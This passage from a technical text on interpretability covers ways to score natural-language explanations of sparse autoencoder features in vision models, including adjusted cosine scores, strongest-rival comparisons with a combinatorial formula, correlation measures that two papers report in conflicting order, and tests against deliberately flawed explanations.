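where $\bar s_{i\cdot}$ is the average of all texts on feature $i$'s images, $\bar s_{\cdot i}$ is the average of feature $i$'s explanation on all features' images, and $\bar s$ is the overall average. The second term corrects for images that have high cosines with any text, and the third for texts that have high cosines with any image.

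An invented example with three features shows the effect. The explanation of the brick feature is the vague "a patterned surface".

| Text | Branch images | Dalmatian images | Brick images |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Thin, tangled branches" | 0.200 | 0.150 | 0.160 |
| "Dalmatian" | 0.140 | 0.260 | 0.140 |
| "A patterned surface" | 0.205 | 0.215 | 0.210 |

The brick feature's vague explanation has a higher raw score (0.210) than the branch feature's correct one (0.200). It even scores higher than the correct explanation on the branch images. The adjusted scores are 0.058 for the Dalmatian feature, 0.035 for the branch feature and 0.017 for the brick feature, so the vague explanation now ranks last. For 1,000 features with five images each, the full table requires five million cosines, but it reuses the 5,000 image vectors from the ordinary score.

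Ranks are easier to explain than adjusted cosines. If a feature's own explanation scores higher than 950 of 999 others on the same images, it is at about the 95th percentile, while an unrelated text would be at the 50th on average. A vague text can still rank well for many features, so it is better to subtract each text's average score before ranking.

A stricter version subtracts only the score of the strongest rival text. A text about branches should score higher than "bird" and "leaves", and scoring well above the average of 999 mostly irrelevant texts doesn't show that it does. Many of the image regions that Liu and colleagues tested had the same weakness.

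The result of this stricter test depends on the number of rivals. Liu and colleagues give a formula for the effect. If $m$ of $N$ possible rivals are stronger than the true explanation, the chance that a random selection of $k$ contains at least one of them is

$$q=1-\binom{N-m}{k}\Big/\binom{N}{k}.$$

Suppose 10 of 1,000 texts score higher than the true explanation. If we draw 10 rivals at random from the 1,000, at least one will outscore the explanation about 10% of the time. If we draw 100, the same explanation will lose about 65% of the time. A paper that reports how often explanations beat their strongest rival should therefore also report the number of rivals.

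The strongest rival explanation may also be correct. A large SAE can have several features for branches, and "bare twigs" would be a reasonable explanation of any of them. Removing rivals that a sentence-similarity model rates as close to the explanation solves this, but it may also remove "dog" as a rival to "Dalmatian", which is the comparison that matters. Writing a few difficult rivals for each feature is safer. For the branch feature, these could be a broader term ("plant"), a similar object ("wire"), a frequent companion ("bird") and a description of the mask ("scattered fragments").

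None of these versions uses images on which the feature is inactive. Correlating the feature's activation with the text's similarity over many whole images includes them, and correlation passes the sanity checks of Oikarinen and colleagues that a score on top images alone cannot pass. But the result seems to depend heavily on the details of the calculation. Two papers report such correlations, computed with SigLIP for the final layer of a ResNet-50. In the crowdsourced study, Oikarinen and colleagues report 0.190 for CLIP-Dissect and 0.153 for Describe-and-Dissect, a method that relies on a language model. Zaigrajew and colleagues report the opposite order, with 0.033 for CLIP-Dissect and 0.066 for Describe-and-Dissect.

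Sampling error is too small to explain the reversal. Oikarinen and colleagues use SigLIP's estimate of the probability that the concept is present, while Zaigrajew and colleagues describe their measure as a similarity. The two papers may also have run different versions of Describe-and-Dissect. Anyone who uses such a correlation should check whether the methods rank in the same order when similarities are replaced with probabilities.

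A researcher can test any version of the score on deliberately flawed explanations. The test starts with about 100 features whose explanations several people accept. A language model then rewrites each explanation in three ways, making it broader, narrower or contextually biased. The share of features for which the accepted explanation scores highest directly measures how well the score separates good explanations from bad ones. With 100 features, a share of 80% has a standard error of 4 points, which is precise enough to distinguish a useful score from one that picks among the four explanations at random.
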